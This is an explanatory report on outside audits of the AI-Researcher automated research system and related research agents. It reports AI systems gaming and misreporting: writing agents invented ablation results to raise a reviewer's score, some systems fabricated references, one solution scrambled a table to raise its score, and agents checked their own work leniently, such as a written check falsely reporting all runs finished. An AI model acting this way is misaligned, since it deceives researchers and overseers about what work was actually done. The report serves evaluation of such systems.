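The fullest outside test of AI-Researcher comes from Google. In *ScientistOne*, Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026) had five research systems write 15 papers each, then audited all 75 against the code, scores and references behind them. ScientistOne is also their own system, which they designed to pass this kind of audit, so they were not neutral judges of its rivals. But they reran the code, whereas the HKU lab's LLM judges only compared finished manuscripts.

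### The ScientistOne audit

The papers dealt with five problems in computer systems:

- Prism: placing language models on a group of graphics processors
- Cloudcast: copying data across cloud networks at the lowest cost
- EPLB: balancing the load of a model made up of many specialised parts
- LLM-SQL: arranging a table so that a language model can reuse earlier computation as it reads the rows
- TXN: ordering database transactions so that they finish sooner.

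Every system used Gemini 3.1 Pro as its backbone model and wrote three papers per problem, which makes this a fairer comparison of designs than most. Each problem came with starter code and a program that scores solutions, so the audit tested how well AI-Researcher solves a given problem and writes it up. It did not test whether AI-Researcher can find a good research question in a reading list.

Meng and colleagues first reran each solution to see whether it reproduced the score in the paper. They allowed a difference of

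max(1%, 3σ / |s̄|)

where s̄ is the average score over repeated runs and σ is the standard deviation. They left out the EPLB papers because scores on that problem depend partly on the speed of the machine. They then looked for solutions that broke the rules of the task, searched scholarly databases for every reference, and compared each paper's description of its method with the code. For this last check, they counted a mismatch only if the paper described a fundamentally different algorithm. The table also shows how many papers an automated reviewer accepted.

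| System | Scores reproduced | Broke task rules | Invented references | Code matched method | Papers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Researcher | 9 of 12 | 1 of 15 | 21 of 222 | 12 of 15 | 2 of 15 |
| AI Scientist-v2 | 5 of 12 | 10 of 15 | 0 of 159 | 5 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 5 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 3 of 196 | 3 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| DeepScientist | 11 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 42 of 201 | 5 of 15 | 1 of 15 |
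| ScientistOne | 12 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 337 | 14 of 15 | 6 of 15 |

AI Scientist-v2, the successor to Sakana AI's original system, is built for machine-learning experiments and was a poor fit for these problems. Meng and colleagues advise against comparing its results on task rules and code with those of the other systems.

Compared with the other older systems, AI-Researcher did best at describing its own code. It led AutoResearchClaw and DeepScientist by a wide margin, and since all three used the same backbone model, its design probably explains some of the gap. Meng and colleagues attribute AutoResearchClaw's poor result to a writing agent that never sees how the solution works. AI-Researcher's Documentation Agent, by contrast, receives the code. When AI-Researcher failed, the paper usually described a more sophisticated method than the program used. For example, one Prism paper described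 iterated local search, but the code used simulated annealing, a different search technique.

AI-Researcher's weakest point was its references, nearly one in ten of which matched no real publication. Meng and colleagues attribute this to the system writing references from the model's memory. Several of the invented papers are named after the task, such as "EPLB: Load Balancing for Expert Parallelism in Large Language Models", and another lists "John Doe" as its first author. AI-Researcher's papers also cited an average of 19.5 different sources but listed only 15.8, which suggests that some citations had no entry in the reference list. The audit checked only whether each referenced paper exists, so it would have missed real papers cited for claims they don't contain.

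Of the three AI-Researcher papers that failed the score check, one reported no scores, and the other two reported scores that differed from the rerun by 1–4%. Differences this small could come from random variation between runs. But Meng and colleagues found that when there were small differences across the audited systems, the paper's result was consistently better than the rerun's.

AI-Researcher's one rule violation was in an LLM-SQL paper. Its program moved values between columns within each row, which raised the score for reusable computation but scrambled the table. Meng and colleagues found the same trick in one ScientistOne solution and one DeepScientist solution, but they counted a violation only when most of their five LLM judges flagged it, and too few flagged those two. The difference between AI-Researcher's 1 and ScientistOne's 0 therefore reflects how the judges voted, not what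 the systems did.

AI-Researcher's solutions were often good. Its best TXN score was 4,311, compared with 2,725 for the human baseline and 3,906 for ScientistOne. But on Cloudcast, its best solution cost 17% more than the human one (734 versus 626). Meng and colleagues write that all the systems matched or beat human experts on all five problems, but their table contradicts this.

The automated reviewer, ScholarPeer, gave AI-Researcher's papers an average of 3.4 out of 10, the highest among the older systems but below ScientistOne's 4.5. With only 15 papers per system, a lead of two acceptances to one or none could easily be chance. ScholarPeer rated the papers 3.1 out of 4 for clarity but only 1.9 for soundness. They averaged 7.1 equations, more than twice as many as any other system's, and had almost no figures. AI-Researcher's writing checklist, which calls for equations for all important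 modules, may partly explain the number of equations.

Several of ScholarPeer's developers also worked on ScientistOne, and it runs on the same Gemini model that wrote the papers, so it is not an independent reviewer. Meng and colleagues also had to change 19 of AI-Researcher's source files to make it work on their tasks, and they acknowledge that its original developers might have got better results. People did confirm every failure in the first three checks, though, and the researchers expect the audit missed others. The figures for invented references and unreproducible scores are therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

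### Comparisons with Jr. AI Scientist and DeepScientist

Two earlier studies rated publicly available papers from AI research systems. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues, 2025) also presented a system that tries to improve on one existing paper and its code. *DeepScientist* (Weng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) presented one that runs for weeks and tests large numbers of ideas. Weng's team is the Westlake group whose website shares AI-Researcher's name.

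Both teams used DeepReviewer-14B, a language model trained to review papers and rate them from 1 to 10.

| System | Papers | Rating from Miyai and colleagues | Rating from Weng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Researcher | 7 | 3.25 | 2.57 |
| AI Scientist | 10 | 3.30 | 3.35 |
| AI Scientist-v2 | 3 | 2.75 | 2.33 |
| CycleResearcher | 6 | 3.92 | 3.75 |
| Zochi | 2 | 4.50 | 4.63 |
| The team's own system | 3 and 5 | 5.75 | 5.90 |

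In Miyai and colleagues' test, AI-Researcher's best paper scored 4.25 and its worst scored 2.50. In Weng and colleagues' test, DeepReviewer accepted none of the seven AI-Researcher papers.

The two teams probably rated the same seven papers, yet their averages differ by 0.68 points, while the original AI Scientist's average changed by only 0.05. Weng and colleagues describe a reviewer that can search for outside information, and a difference in that setting may explain the discrepancy. Whatever the cause, a half-point gap between two systems in this table means little.

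The selection of papers favoured the testers' own systems. Miyai and colleagues generated 18 papers and chose three by hand, although all 18 still averaged 5.30. In Weng and colleagues' project, three human experts supervised the runs and filtered out hallucinations. Three human reviewers gave the DeepScientist papers an average of 5.00, almost a point below DeepReviewer's. Weng and colleagues also warn that public papers may be a curated selection. If the HKU lab published its better examples, AI-Researcher's typical output would rate even lower.

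The ranking of AI-Researcher and DeepScientist depends on the test. DeepScientist was far ahead in its developers' study, but in the ScientistOne audit, the reviewer ScholarPeer gave AI-Researcher 3.4 and DeepScientist 2.5. The audit used different tasks, a different reviewer and the same backbone model for both systems, and it gave DeepScientist much less time to explore ideas.

### Why a reviewer can miss invented results

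A reviewer that reads only the manuscript can notice that two tables disagree or that a conclusion goes beyond the data, but it can't tell whether an experiment took place. If a system invents plausible numbers and uses them consistently, the text looks the same as an honest report.

While Miyai and colleagues were developing their system, an AI reviewer criticized a paper for having too few ablation studies. The writing agent then made some up, and the review score rose. A system that revises its papers to satisfy such a reviewer can therefore learn to add false results.

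The team told the agent not to invent data and gave it clearer summaries of the real experiments. The summaries helped more than the instruction, but neither solved the problem. The three papers they selected still described minor experiments that nobody had run. Some of the papers they didn't select had higher review scores but, on inspection, more invented numbers and claims.

Meng and colleagues give a more extreme example from AutoResearchClaw. One of its papers reported a score of about 1.5 million on a scale that runs from 0 to 1. The system had calculated a different quantity, presented it as the benchmark score, and compared it with a baseline measured in the same way. The paper was internally consistent, so only someone who knew the benchmark or reran the code would have spotted the mistake.

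The HKU lab's own judges had the same limitation, and its separate checks of the code did not show whether the papers' numbers came from the experiments.

### Conference acceptance, popularity and maintenance

Reports about the project call its NeurIPS paper, by Tang and colleagues, a spotlight, but the conference's official page for the paper doesn't mention that distinction. Paper Copilot's *NeurIPS 2025 Venue Overview* counts 683 spotlights among 5,275 accepted papers, or about 13%. A spotlight would be a judgement on the paper that humans wrote about AI-Researcher and would not mean that the papers AI-Researcher generates meet the conference's standard.

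The code attracted a lot of interest. Ecosyste.ms recorded 1,574 stars and 201 forks (copies users make to change the code) on 6 June 2025. By April 2026, SourcePulse showed 5,213 stars, 271 of them added in the previous 30 days, even though work on the code had slowed. People can give a star without installing the program, so these figures measure interest better than use.

The code shows fewer signs of an active community. Ecosyste.ms counted 41 open issues in June 2025, a category that includes bug reports, questions and requests. SourcePulse recorded no new issues and two proposed code changes in the 30 days before its listing. Full documentation was still "on its way".

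In the audit, Meng and colleagues had to repeat 6 of AI-Researcher's 15 runs because of limits on the Gemini service or crashes in the Docker container. They also repaired the LaTeX files of four papers by hand, fixing faults such as a corrupted bibliography. Some of these problems may come from adapting the system to new tasks, but a user who enters a reading list may have to do some debugging to get a finished paper.

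Other researchers have compared their own systems with AI-Researcher, and at least one team has borrowed from it. Miyai and colleagues adopted its practice of outlining a paper before writing the full text. They also credit it with handling projects with several code files, while both versions of the AI Scientist worked with only one. Like Weng and colleagues, they criticise earlier automated systems in general for lacking a clear scientific goal, which they say leads to discoveries of little value.

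### Research agents in 2026

Before the AI Scientist paper appeared in Nature in March 2026, one of the system's manuscripts had passed peer review at an ICLR 2025 workshop. The Vector Institute calls this manuscript the first fully AI-written paper to pass formal review. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, so it was much easier to get into than the main conference.

By autumn, researchers were testing agents with much stronger backbone models. For *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked ten scientists, most of them from US national laboratories, for unpublished ideas that would extend their own papers. The scientists also set the conditions a successful paper had to meet. Nine agents, not including AI-Researcher, each attempted 15 of these projects in fields such as quantum computing and plasma physics. The agents received the idea, the original paper, its code and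 its data, so the task resembled Level 1 of the HKU benchmark more than Level 2.

None of the 135 papers met all the conditions, and 114 failed the integrity check. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed that check on 11 of its 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on 6 and Claude Opus 5.5 on 4. The other six agents never passed. One failed criterion was enough to fail a paper, and GPT-6 Astra met 97.8% of the individual integrity criteria. On 4 of its 15 projects, it met at least 90% of the scientists' conditions for success.

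Lee and colleagues examined the records of 64 runs and found that in 58 of them the agent checked its own work too leniently. In one case, Claude Fable 5 planned a set of experiments but left four out of the schedule. It then used the same faulty schedule to write a program to check that all the experiments were complete, and the program reported that all 41 runs had finished. AI-Researcher's Code Agent has a similar weakness, since it also declares its own work complete.

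Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, reanalysed the same 135 papers to see what had gone wrong. They looked at the criteria that compare a paper with its code:

| Agent | Share of code-paper checks failed |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 28% |
| Six other agents | 56–84% |

These percentages aren't comparable to AI-Researcher's 3 mismatches in 15 papers, because the ScientistOne audit accepted simplified descriptions. These checks also counted discrepancies in detail, such as a paper that reported 400 passes through the training data when the logs recorded 320.

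Alfaqeeh and colleagues also traced a sample of reported numbers back to the agents' files. Of the 53 numbers without proper support, 47 appeared in the files but belonged to something else. An agent might report a baseline's result as its own method's, or give the result of a single run as an average. Searching the files for a reported number would therefore miss most of these errors.

The pass rates depend partly on the judge. GPT-6 Astra graded all the papers, including its own. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of them, it passed 12 on integrity, while GPT-6 Astra had passed 6. Claude still rated the papers by OpenAI's agents as the most reliable.
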